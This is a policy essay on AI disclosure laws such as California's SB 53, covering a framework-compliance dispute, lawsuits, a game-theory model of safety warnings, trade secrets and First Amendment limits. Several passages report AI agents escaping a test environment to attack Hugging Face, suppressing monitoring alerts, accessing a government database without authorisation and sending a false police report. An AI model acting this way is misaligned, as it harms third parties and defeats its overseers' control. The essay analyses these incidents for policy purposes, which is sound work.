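The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking that framework and therefore the law. OpenAI disputes this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards for any model with a high cybersecurity rating, meant to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

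OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had explained the intended meaning in the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It also said the model had not shown long-range autonomy.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the case depended on measuring long-range autonomy, for which the company said it had no definitive test. It relied instead on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project argued that these could not rule the ability out, because an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

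The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating. Nolan does not report that OpenAI added any safeguard in response to the complaint.

SB 53 made the argument more serious because critics could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, not just a promise. They could also be specific, because OpenAI had published the rating, the framework and its reasons for leaving out the safeguards.

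But the dispute also shows why a developer might prefer vague commitments. Suppose one company promises to have an outside team attack every model with a high cybersecurity rating for two weeks before release. If it allows only ten days, anyone who learns the dates can prove a violation. A second company promises only testing "appropriate to the model's risk profile". It would be much harder to fine, because it could allow ten days, or two, and still argue that it had complied.

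The episode shows that unclear wording became useful once a broken commitment could bring a fine. It doesn't show that SB 53 caused the unclear wording, because OpenAI wrote its framework as a voluntary policy. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 lets companies choose their own safety plan and change it as needed.

Companies also face some pressure to be specific. A very vague framework may put off cautious customers and attract criticism from groups like the Midas Project. New York's firmer wording may make an empty promise harder to defend. But a company can describe its procedures in detail and still leave the decisive condition vague.

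### An incident outside the reporting rules

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The company announced the incident on 21 July.

SB 53 did not require that announcement. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites reporting by Politico, the attack fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules. The law treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, but this one exposed data. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls is also reportable, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it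 and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI also did not have to publish a report on the models, because it had not released them.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes a few days after OpenAI did. This looks a little like unravelling, since silence from the other large developers might have started to seem suspicious. But OpenAI could hardly have kept its incident secret, because the victim already knew. An escape that no outsider noticed would have been much easier to hide. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose attacks by their agents.

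OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in August. It also began moving tests into more isolated environments, with restricted internet access and added monitoring. The company said that stronger security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

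These are changes in what a developer does, and it could not have made them just by rewriting documents. The most obvious cause was the attack. Public embarrassment may have added pressure, but the publicity did not result from a disclosure mandate.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still being trained or evaluated. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development, including protection against models that evade a company's internal controls.

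The proposal would close the gap that the July attack exposed, but it defines an incident narrowly. If agents took over part of a developer's own network and went no further, that would not count as an incident under the monitoring rule, because no third party would have lost anything. It would still be a serious warning that the developer can't contain its agents.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before Governor Newsom signed it, so its change of position made some observers suspicious. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could burden smaller rivals, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. Calvin welcomed the request because policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release. OpenAI did not say whether it would support the same monitoring as a voluntary industry practice if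 the amendment failed. The legislature had only a few days left in its session.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The California Department of Justice argues in its announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments.

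The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance as the two legal grounds in its caption. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance is an old doctrine about conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. SB 53 is not in the caption. A breach of another statute can support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, but the complaint's introduction relies on unsafe testing and misleading statements.

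In his complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies. If a court agrees, OpenAI could be liable for false assurances about safety even though it made them voluntarily. California could already punish such statements before it passed SB 53, so the law's ban on misleading statements may add less than it appears to.

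California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The gap may have an innocent explanation. Investigators may have asked for every minor escape while OpenAI publicly reported only those it considered important, or the company may have found more incidents after publishing its count. But outsiders could not have known that the 27 were a selection. The larger number emerged because the state was investigating and could compel answers. The California Department of Justice announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that Bonta's office had served the company with a subpoena at the end of September.

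According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta accuses the company of obstructing the investigation.

OpenAI rejects the state's account. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. He described the company's response to the July attack as extensive and transparent, saying it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said OpenAI had cooperated constructively with the attorney general's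 office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

The claim that the problem extends beyond OpenAI has some support. Four days before the state sued, a group of nonprofits filed a separate case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that gained unauthorized access to an Australian government health database, and an Anthropic model that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These are also allegations, and similar failures elsewhere would not excuse OpenAI's.

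Both sides in the California case use OpenAI's own publications. Pusateri points to them as evidence that the company is taking the problem seriously. Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts, and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Another developer's lawyers could conclude from this that candid reports are dangerous, or equally that partial reports are worse, because OpenAI now looks as if it was hiding the incidents it left out.

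The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each and held both OpenAI entities liable, the fines would total $400,000, though it might count violations very differently. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged practices and to change how it operates. An order to change its testing would affect OpenAI far more than a $400,000 fine, but the order would come from general law, not from a duty to disclose.

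### Has a disclosure duty changed a test or a safeguard?

There is no well-documented case yet of a disclosure mandate leading a frontier developer to run a new test, add a safeguard or delay a release. The closest candidate is OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to pause some internal work on Astra, a forthcoming model. The company said that Astra had reached a critical threshold, meaning it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and that the pause would last until stronger security controls were in place.

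OpenAI may have paused partly to comply with SB 53. But its agents had attacked another company only a month earlier, so its managers had strong reasons to be careful with a model that was even better at hacking, whatever the law required. Outsiders cannot tell how much the legal duty contributed to the pause.

Companies have also strengthened safeguards after testing, without any such duty. Wan and colleagues note that several developers said in 2025 that they had needed extra protections to reduce biological risks to an acceptable level before release. This suggests that testing against a framework can affect what a company releases, but the evidence comes from before SB 53 took effect and rests on the companies' own accounts.

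A new or revised framework from around January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, would show that a company had written what the law required. Showing that the law also changed the company's practice would require a comparison with what it did before. Suppose a framework newly promises outside evaluators two weeks with each model. If they already had two weeks with the previous model, the company has only written down its existing practice. If they had three days, the law may have led to the extra eleven, provided the company keeps its promise and had no other reason to make it.

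Comparing developers' testing before and after January 2026 would not show whether SB 53 changed it, because their models changed too. A developer might run 10 dangerous-capability tests on its 2025 model and 14 on its 2026 model. If its old policy already required four more tests once a model became good enough at hacking, it would have run all 14 even without SB 53. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute arose because a model had reached a higher risk category for the first time, and more models are likely to do the same.

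An improvement between 2025 and late 2026 could have several causes. The EU's requirements took effect five months before SB 53's, and a company could have started preparing for SB 53 as soon as Newsom signed it. The Hugging Face attack then gave every developer a reason to improve its security.

A comparison over time could also hide a real effect. The Transparency Index suggests that some companies were publishing less each year. If that decline would otherwise have continued, a law that stopped it would appear to have changed nothing. Bommasani and colleagues warn that it is "notoriously difficult" to establish why companies change their behavior, because companies rarely give their reasons and usually have several.

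Comparing models within one company might be more informative. If a developer began testing models above SB 53's computing threshold more thoroughly in 2026 but did not change its testing of slightly smaller ones, the law would be a plausible cause. The comparison would still be imperfect, because the larger models are probably more dangerous and deserve more testing anyway.

Internal records would be better evidence than any of these comparisons. An email in which a manager orders a test because the release report has to mention it, or a lawyer deletes a promise from a draft framework, would show the incentive affecting a decision. The California lawsuit could reveal some OpenAI records of this kind if it reaches discovery, when each side must hand over evidence.

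## Competition, secrecy and the cost of disclosure

Competitors and criminals can also read a system card. Opponents of disclosure mandates argue that the information may speed up a dangerous race between developers, give away trade secrets or help attackers, and that producing it costs small companies too much. In the United States, they also argue that the Constitution limits the government's right to require disclosure.

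### A warning that rivals can read

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to 11 partners and more than 40 other organizations so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

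The announcement warned software maintainers, but it also revealed to competitors that Anthropic had built a model with these abilities. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the announcement "fear-based marketing", and analyzes mathematically how a rival might respond to such a warning.

In Ding's model, a developer has found proof of a dangerous capability and can publish a warning or stay silent. A warning lets defenders act, for example by patching software. It doesn't disclose how advanced the developer's research is, but a rival can infer that the research is more likely to be advanced, because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. The rival then keeps to its research schedule or accelerates, perhaps by starting a training run early. Accelerating benefits the rival more if the developer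 is ahead, as long as the rival can still catch up. But accelerating is also riskier if the danger is real, because an accident would hurt both companies.

Suppose that 60% of the developers with a dangerous finding are advanced (*q* in Ding's notation), and that the rival gains from accelerating only if at least 40% of published warnings come from advanced developers (*u*). Publishing a warning is worth 1.4 to the developer, in arbitrary units, because it makes an accident less likely. If the rival then accelerates, a less advanced developer loses 1, while an advanced one loses 2 because its lead also shrinks. Preparing the warning, which may involve outside checks and removing sensitive details, costs anything from 0 to 4, with every amount equally likely.

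If the rival never accelerated, 35% of developers of both kinds would publish. Advanced developers would then supply 60% of the warnings, so the rival would want to accelerate. If it always accelerated, publishing would lose advanced developers 2 and gain them 1.4, so all of them would stay silent. Every warning would then come from a less advanced developer, and the rival would have no reason to accelerate. The rival therefore accelerates only some of the time, just often enough to keep the advanced developers' share of warnings at 40%.

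Ding proves that the rival accelerates after a share *b*/*b*† of warnings, where *b* is what publishing is worth and

*b*† = K_H + (1 − *q*)*u*(K_H − K_L)/(*q* − *u*).

K_H is the loss an advanced developer suffers when its rival accelerates, and K_L is the loss for a less advanced developer. In the example, *b*† is 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1)/0.2, or 2.8, so the rival accelerates after half of all warnings. If publishing were worth 2.8 or more, the rival would accelerate after every warning.

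An advanced developer therefore expects to lose 1 by publishing, so it publishes only if preparing the warning costs less than 0.4, which happens 10% of the time. A less advanced developer expects to lose 0.5, so it publishes if the cost is below 0.9, which happens 22.5% of the time. Out of 1,000 dangerous findings, defenders hear about only 150: 60 from the 600 advanced developers and 90 from the 400 less advanced ones.

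Paying developers to publish warnings yields more of them, but a larger share then lead the rival to accelerate. A reward of 0.28 per warning raises the number published from 150 to 180, and the number that lead the rival to accelerate from 75 to 108. Advanced developers still supply 40% of the warnings, so an official who tracked only that share would not see that the race had sped up.

A confidential channel does better. Suppose developers can report to a smaller group of defenders without the rival knowing, and each developer values such a report at 1. An advanced developer gains an extra 0.4 by going public but loses 2 each time the rival accelerates. If the rival accelerated after more than a fifth of public warnings, the expected loss would exceed 0.4, so every advanced developer would report confidentially and the rival would have no reason to respond to the remaining public warnings.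 The rival therefore accelerates after exactly a fifth of public warnings.

If the law required developers to publish every dangerous finding, 60% of the reports would come from advanced developers. That is above the rival's 40% threshold, so the rival would accelerate after each report.

### Whether the warnings still make people safer

Disclosure can speed up a rival, but it also helps defenders by alerting them to the danger. Suppose each public warning cuts the chance of an accident by 1.4 percentage points, each confidential report cuts it by 1 point, and each acceleration raises it by 1 point. These figures fit the example if the developer values each point at 1. The table uses Ding's equations to compare the options with a world where nobody can send a warning.

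| **For every 1,000 dangerous findings** | **Public warnings** | **Confidential reports** | **Accelerations** | **Accidents avoided** | **Accidents avoided if each acceleration adds 2 points** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary warnings** | 150 | None | 75 | 1.35 | 0.6 |
| **Voluntary, with a reward of 0.28** | 180 | None | 108 | 1.44 | 0.36 |
| **Voluntary, with a confidential option** | 200 | 70 | 40 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
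| **Compulsory publication** | 1,000 | None | 1,000 | 4 | 6 more accidents |

Compulsory publication causes by far the most acceleration, yet in the fifth column it also prevents the most accidents, because defenders learn about every danger and each warning prevents more harm than a faster rival causes. In the last column, acceleration adds a second point of risk that falls on people neither company takes into account, so a mandate causes accidents while voluntary warnings still prevent a few. The objection to a mandate therefore depends on whether a warning helps defenders prevent more harm than a rival causes by hurrying.

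Defenders can usually patch a software flaw once they know about it. They may be able to do much less after a warning that a model can help design a pathogen, if no vaccine or screening method is ready. Ding's argument is stronger for that kind of warning.

Ding also proves that voluntary warnings in this model always reduce accident risk if a developer's only reward for publishing is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too. Preparing a warning uses resources, and publishing it harms the developer by helping a rival move faster, so such a developer publishes only if the warning prevents more accident risk than it adds.

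That guarantee fails if the developer gets something else from publishing, such as publicity, a subsidy or legal protection. In Ding's numerical example, a large enough reward makes the rival accelerate after every warning, and the warnings then raise accident risk. Altman's remark therefore has some importance beyond the rivalry between the two companies, because if Anthropic published partly to attract customers, its willingness to publish is weaker evidence that the announcement made people safer.

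The Mythos announcement only partly illustrates the model. Anthropic published benchmark scores with the warning, so rivals could see how capable Mythos was. The partners also included Google, which trains competing models, so even a channel limited to defenders can reach a rival. OpenAI soon expanded its own program for giving trusted users access to cybersecurity tools, but it had run that program since February, and Ding says public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, is a clearer case of a rival reacting to news, though the news was unrelated to safety. OpenAI reported starting that work within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

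Ding's theory also leaves out many things that could change the result. It has only one developer and one rival. It takes the developer's tests as given, so it doesn't cover the risk that a mandate discourages testing. If the developer's lead were too large to close, a warning could persuade the rival to slow down. Rivals may also respond to disclosure by doing less, as medical device makers seem to have done.

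Current mandates mostly avoid the problem because they require publication at release. By then, a rival can buy access to the model and measure its abilities itself, so the system card adds little information about how far ahead the developer is. California collects summaries of the risk from internal use but keeps them confidential. Ding's objection would matter more if a legislature required public reports on models still in training.

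### Trade secrets and information for attackers

Some of what regulators ask developers to disclose has commercial value. California's training-data law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has sued to block the law, partly on the ground that it takes the company's trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). That amendment bars the government from taking private property without paying for it.

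AB 2013 requires developers to disclose fairly general information about their training data, such as its sources, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes that an illustrator might learn where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. A competitor would also learn little from a statement that a model was trained on public websites. The name of an unusual supplier, or the proportions in which a developer mixed its data, could be much more useful to them.

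Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that companies have a reason to exaggerate the dangers of disclosure. A principal-agent problem arises when an agent, who is supposed to act for others, can serve their own interests because the others can't see what the agent is doing. Cofone and Strandburg treat companies that make important decisions about people as agents of the public, at least to some degree. A company may keep a system secret to stop applicants from cheating or competitors from copying it. But the same secrecy can hide bias or poor work, and outsiders can't easily tell why the company wants it.

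The proposal therefore starts with information that is safe to publish. Suppose a bank's software wrongly rejects 20% of creditworthy women and 10% of creditworthy men. Publishing those rates wouldn't help an applicant cheat or a rival build the software. Publishing that the software gives extra points to people with a landline would be riskier, because applicants could install one just to get a loan. Under the proposal, the gap in error rates would be enough to require an explanation from the bank. If the explanation was poor, the bank would have to disclose more, but it could limit the sensitive details to certain audiences.

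This is a good answer to companies that cite secrecy to avoid disaggregated evaluations. Google's Gemini card also left out human comparison scores that rivals had published, which supports the suspicion that secrecy is sometimes an excuse. But Cofone and Strandburg's argument is about incentives, and doesn't show how often companies overstate the danger of disclosure.

It also doesn't settle the question for cyberattacks and weapons. The cheating they discuss is done by people the system assesses, such as job candidates, and the worst result is usually a bad decision. A terrorist who learns which prompts get past a model's safeguards could do far more damage, so a regulator should be slower to assume that the company is bluffing.

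Even here, a developer can often publish the result without the method. For example, it can report in a system card that testers got past a model's safeguards in three of 20 attempts, but leave out the prompts they used. Attackers would learn from that figure that the safeguards can fail, but most would have assumed so anyway. Customers and regulators learn more from it, since they may be comparing several models.

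Timing can help too. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it described flaws that maintainers had already repaired. For many of the others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a document but doesn't reveal its contents. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company hasn't changed the text. Anthropic can therefore prove that it had the finding in April without helping anyone exploit it.

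Delaying disclosure works less well when nobody can fix the problem. If a developer has publicly released a model's weights, it can't add safeguards to the copies people have already downloaded, so there may never be a safe time to publish a way around the original safeguards.

SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Redaction keeps the law from forcing the most dangerous disclosures, but it also gives developers a respectable reason to hide embarrassing results, and readers of the public version can't check whether that reason is true.

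### What disclosure costs a small developer

Secrecy matters to companies of every size, but the cost of writing reports falls more heavily on small ones. Suppose a safety report takes three months of work by five specialists, each of whom costs $400,000 a year. The report then costs $500,000, which is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 10% for one that earns $5 million.

Writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology startups, Perault argues in *AI Model Facts* that disclosure rules burden startups more than large companies. Large companies can spread the work among lawyers, policy staff and outside auditors, while a startup may not have a single lawyer. Penalties for mistakes add to the cost because a company must check everything it publishes, and different rules in 50 states would add more. Perault predicts that heavy disclosure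 rules will leave the market to the largest developers.

Perault would instead require a short fact sheet for each base model, meaning a model that a developer trained itself and that others may adapt. It could list:

- the date at which the model's training data ends
- the model's release date and the languages it supports
- the location of the developer's headquarters
- a link to the terms of service
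- scores on well-established benchmarks, if producing them is not too burdensome

Startups that adapt someone else's model would not have to describe how the original developer trained it, which is sensible because they usually don't know.

The sheet would be easy to produce and read, but it would contain almost no information about safety or fairness. It has no place for dangerous-capability tests, safeguards, incidents or error rates by group, so a developer could complete it without running any safety tests. Perault expects companies to compete by publishing more than the law requires, but falling participation in the Transparency Index offers little support for that expectation.

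Andreessen Horowitz stands to gain if the companies it invests in have fewer duties. This is a reason to ask for figures, which Perault doesn't give, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Evidence from other industries shows why the cost of disclosure is hard to interpret. Coal mines had higher labor costs after the citation rule, and these were part of what it took to reduce injuries. An estimate of the cost of writing reports would leave them out. A mandate that costs developers almost nothing may be well designed, or it may not have changed what they do.

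Much of Perault's objection does not apply to the state laws on frontier AI, because their revenue and computing thresholds exempt small companies from most duties. The laws are also worded similarly, so a developer should be able to reuse most of one state's report in another. The objection is stronger in the EU, where even small developers of general-purpose models have some paperwork.

Exemptions are risky because a small company can cause a large harm. A startup that adapts a downloadable model to screen job applicants might unfairly reject thousands of people without approaching either threshold. Developers also keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power, so a threshold set at a fixed number of operations may gradually exempt more dangerous models. A legislature could reduce the burden in other ways, such as giving small companies a standard form or paying for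 an outside test of a model that looks dangerous.

### When the state can make a company speak

American companies also object to disclosure mandates on principle. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to say what the government wants, and companies can invoke it too. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that whether a disclosure law survives depends largely on which of three standards a court applies. Two of the standards are named after Supreme Court cases.

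| **Standard** | **When courts use it** | **What the state must show** |
|---|---|---|
| ***Zauderer*** | Commercial speech, if the required facts are uncontroversial | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial public interest and isn't unduly burdensome |
| ***Central Hudson*** | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
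| **Strict scrutiny** | Most other laws that dictate what someone must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

Courts uphold most disclosure laws under *Zauderer*, but few laws of any kind under strict scrutiny. They disagree about what counts as commercial speech, which includes advertising but may also cover other information about a product.

Much of the argument is taking place in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In 2024 it blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated content on topics such as hate speech and misinformation. In another case, it blocked a requirement that online services assess the risks their products posed to children. Perault points out that the court applied the First Amendment even to reports that go only to the government. He argues that many proposed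 AI disclosures would fail for the same reasons, since they ask companies to speculate about future risks or bias. If so, keeping SB 53's summaries of internal risk confidential would not be enough to protect them from a First Amendment challenge.

The Ninth Circuit has been more receptive to laws that require factual reports. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), it treated an Oregon law that requires reporting economic information about particular prescription drugs as a regulation of commercial speech, and reversed a ruling against the law.

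The court drew the line more clearly on 9 November 2026, in a case about two California climate laws. One requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that these emissions fall into three scopes. Scope 1 covers a company's own emissions, Scope 2 those from energy it buys, such as electricity, and Scope 3 most other emissions connected with its business, including those of its suppliers and customers. The other law requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report their financial risks from climate change.

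WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) reports that the judges thought the law's Scope 1 and 2 requirements were likely to survive. They found that these reports are commercial speech because they contain facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. They thought the Scope 3 requirements were likely to fail because those reports mostly concern other companies' conduct, and that the entire climate-risk law was likely to fail because it requires companies to answer a speculative and contested question. The ruling was preliminary and one judge partly dissented, so the result could change.

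SB 53 imposes both kinds of duty. A model's release date, the languages it supports, and how much outside evaluators took part in assessing it are facts about the developer's own product and work, much like Scope 1 emissions. A summary of the risk that a model will help kill more than 50 people looks more like the climate-risk report. California could reply that it asks developers to summarize assessments they have already made and doesn't tell them what to conclude. In the social media case, the court suggested a state could require companies to publish their existing policies, which may protect the duty to publish a safety framework.

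Evidence about the effects of disclosure also mattered in the climate ruling. To decide whether the emissions reports advanced the state's interests, the judges relied on studies showing that compulsory Scope 1 and 2 reporting had cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. If a court reviewed SB 53 in the same way, California would want to show that disclosure makes AI developers more careful, but it doesn't yet have comparable studies.

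The lawsuit over AB 2013, the training-data law, is closer to a decision. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while xAI's case continues. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that he considered the summaries commercial speech because they help people compare AI models. But he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test rather than *Zauderer*, and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on its First Amendment claim. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. According to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision by 28 November.

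Some defenders of free speech support the law. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed a brief in the case arguing that AI companies control access to information about their own systems, and that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). On this view, a disclosure law gives the public more to speak and argue about, though this doesn't address a company's objection to the particular words it must publish.

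Fairness disclosures may be harder to defend than training-data summaries. xAI argued that AB 2013 was really an attempt to root out certain kinds of bias, and Bernal rejected the argument partly because nothing in the law requires a company to discuss bias. That reasoning would not protect a law that did require it. Sokhansanj and Arnold think a requirement to assess possible bias is more vulnerable than a requirement to state where data came from, because assessing bias calls for a judgment. A legislature could instead require error rates by group, which are facts, and let readers decide whether they are unfair.

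xAI has also challenged Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. According to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026), it argues that the state would force developers to "embed the state's preferred views" in their products. The Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side, but its argument rests on equal protection, the constitutional rule against unequal treatment by the state, and attacks the duty to prevent unintended discrimination. A ruling on that ground could remove the duty to fix a biased tool without deciding whether a state can make its developer publish the error rates.

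Legislatures that want to avoid losing in court now have a reason to require developers to disclose facts but not judgments. Reports would be shorter and easier to compare, but they would omit some of what readers most need. For example, the developer with the 50-question biology test treats any score below 90% as safe. A state could probably require it to publish the model's score of 88%, and perhaps the 90% rule as an existing policy. The developer would have a better chance of resisting a demand to explain why a model that answers 44 of 50 questions correctly poses no serious danger.

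## Timing, verification and penalties

After a legislature decides which facts developers must disclose, it still has to set a deadline, decide who checks the facts and choose a penalty for hiding them. These choices help determine whether a developer changes its model or only its documentation.

### Before release, after release or every quarter

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March and wants to release it on 15 March. Its safety team needs four weeks to test the model properly and write up the results, and each week of delay would cost the company $20 million in sales.

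If the law requires a report by release day, the company can delay the release and lose $40 million, or tell the team to finish the report in two weeks. Managers racing a competitor will often choose the second. The team may then skip the slowest tests, such as those that need weeks of elicitation, and its best researchers may spend the last days editing the report instead of studying the model. The rule could therefore leave the company with worse evidence, even though it was meant to make the release more careful.

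If the report is due a month after release, the team can finish on 29 March without delaying the launch. But customers will already have used the model for two weeks, and withdrawing it would break the products they have built on it. The company also cannot recall any weights it has published. This is the main case for disclosure before release, when a developer can more easily retrain the model, add filters or restrict access.

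Some choices are hard to reverse even then. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by a working group that advised Governor Newsom after he vetoed SB 1047, draws this lesson from the internet. The internet's early designers built it for a small community of trusted users. In 1988 a student's self-copying program compromised 5% to 10% of connected machines within a day. The report argues that policymakers responded to such incidents one at a time, and that the internet's security flaws were locked in by the time it became commercial.

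A deadline tied to release also doesn't cover the period when only the developer's own staff use the model. During that time, a thief could copy the weights, or the model could sabotage the company's research. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on unreleased models. If every safety task is due on release day, staff may come to assume that the danger starts at release.

Developers might keep a model private to avoid the report. The cost of writing it would rarely be reason enough, since $500,000 is little compared with $20 million a week in sales. Developers would be more tempted if the report would embarrass the company or alert its rivals, and if the model is most valuable for speeding up the company's own research. The public might then know least about the most capable models, including any being used to build more capable successors.

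| **Report due** | **Can the findings change the release?** | **Pressure to rush** | **Covers unreleased models?** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before internal use** | Yes | High, and more often | Yes |
| **By release day** | Yes, if the team finishes in time | High | No |
| **Within a month after release** | No, but they can prompt repairs | Lower | No |
| **Every quarter** | Sometimes | Lower | Yes, if the law includes them |

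A quarterly report is less rushed because no launch depends on it. But a company may build and start using a new model between reports, and outsiders then have to judge it by the old model's results. That is reasonable if models improve gradually and each set of safeguards is strong enough for the models the company might have six months later. It would be much less reasonable if AI systems began to speed up AI research.

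Requiring developers to report before they use a model internally would provide the evidence before the risk arises, but it would create the same rush at an earlier stage. The requirement would also be hard to define, because companies train and update internal models continuously. Companies would also resist telling rivals about unreleased models.

The best compromise is probably to require the main test results before release and a fuller account every quarter. California's SB 53 is already close to this, since it requires public release reports and confidential summaries of risk from internal use. But it gives little detail on what those summaries should contain.

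### What to disclose about internal models

Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list. They include any model that a developer uses for sensitive internal work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining its computer systems, even if customers can use the same model. The list covers what the models can do, what staff use them for, which safeguards apply and who is in charge. Four questions take priority because the answers should be useful to outsiders without costing companies much:

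- Which worrying behaviors does the developer watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models in areas such as hacking?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

The last question could affect behavior most directly. A company that has to report that experts review 10% of the changes has a reason to raise that figure. But it could do so by having engineers approve hundreds of changes without reading them, so the question also covers how the reviews are done.

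Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate periodic report to an extra section in a system card, because much internal use is not tied to a particular release. They would require a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company significantly changes how it uses its models. If little has changed, the report could mostly confirm the previous one. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details. This would limit the risk of revealing how to evade a company's monitoring, or of prompting rivals to speed up by showing them how much computing power the company devotes to internal research.

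Even if disclosures are confidential, a company may look less closely at its own practices if it must report what it finds, even only to a regulator. It may also point to a competitor's weaker safeguards to justify its own. Outsiders would have little chance of catching a false answer because they can't use the models. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record could be used against them later. That seems optimistic if only a company's own employees could contradict the record.

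### What an auditor can check

Suppose a system card reports that testers got past a model's safeguards in three of 20 attempts, or 15%. A reader can ask whether 20 attempts were enough, but an auditor with access to the company's logs might find 40 more, 18 of them successful, which would raise the rate to 35%. Auditors can also check whether the company tested the version it sold, run the model with its safeguards off, and ask staff whether anyone removed a warning from the draft.

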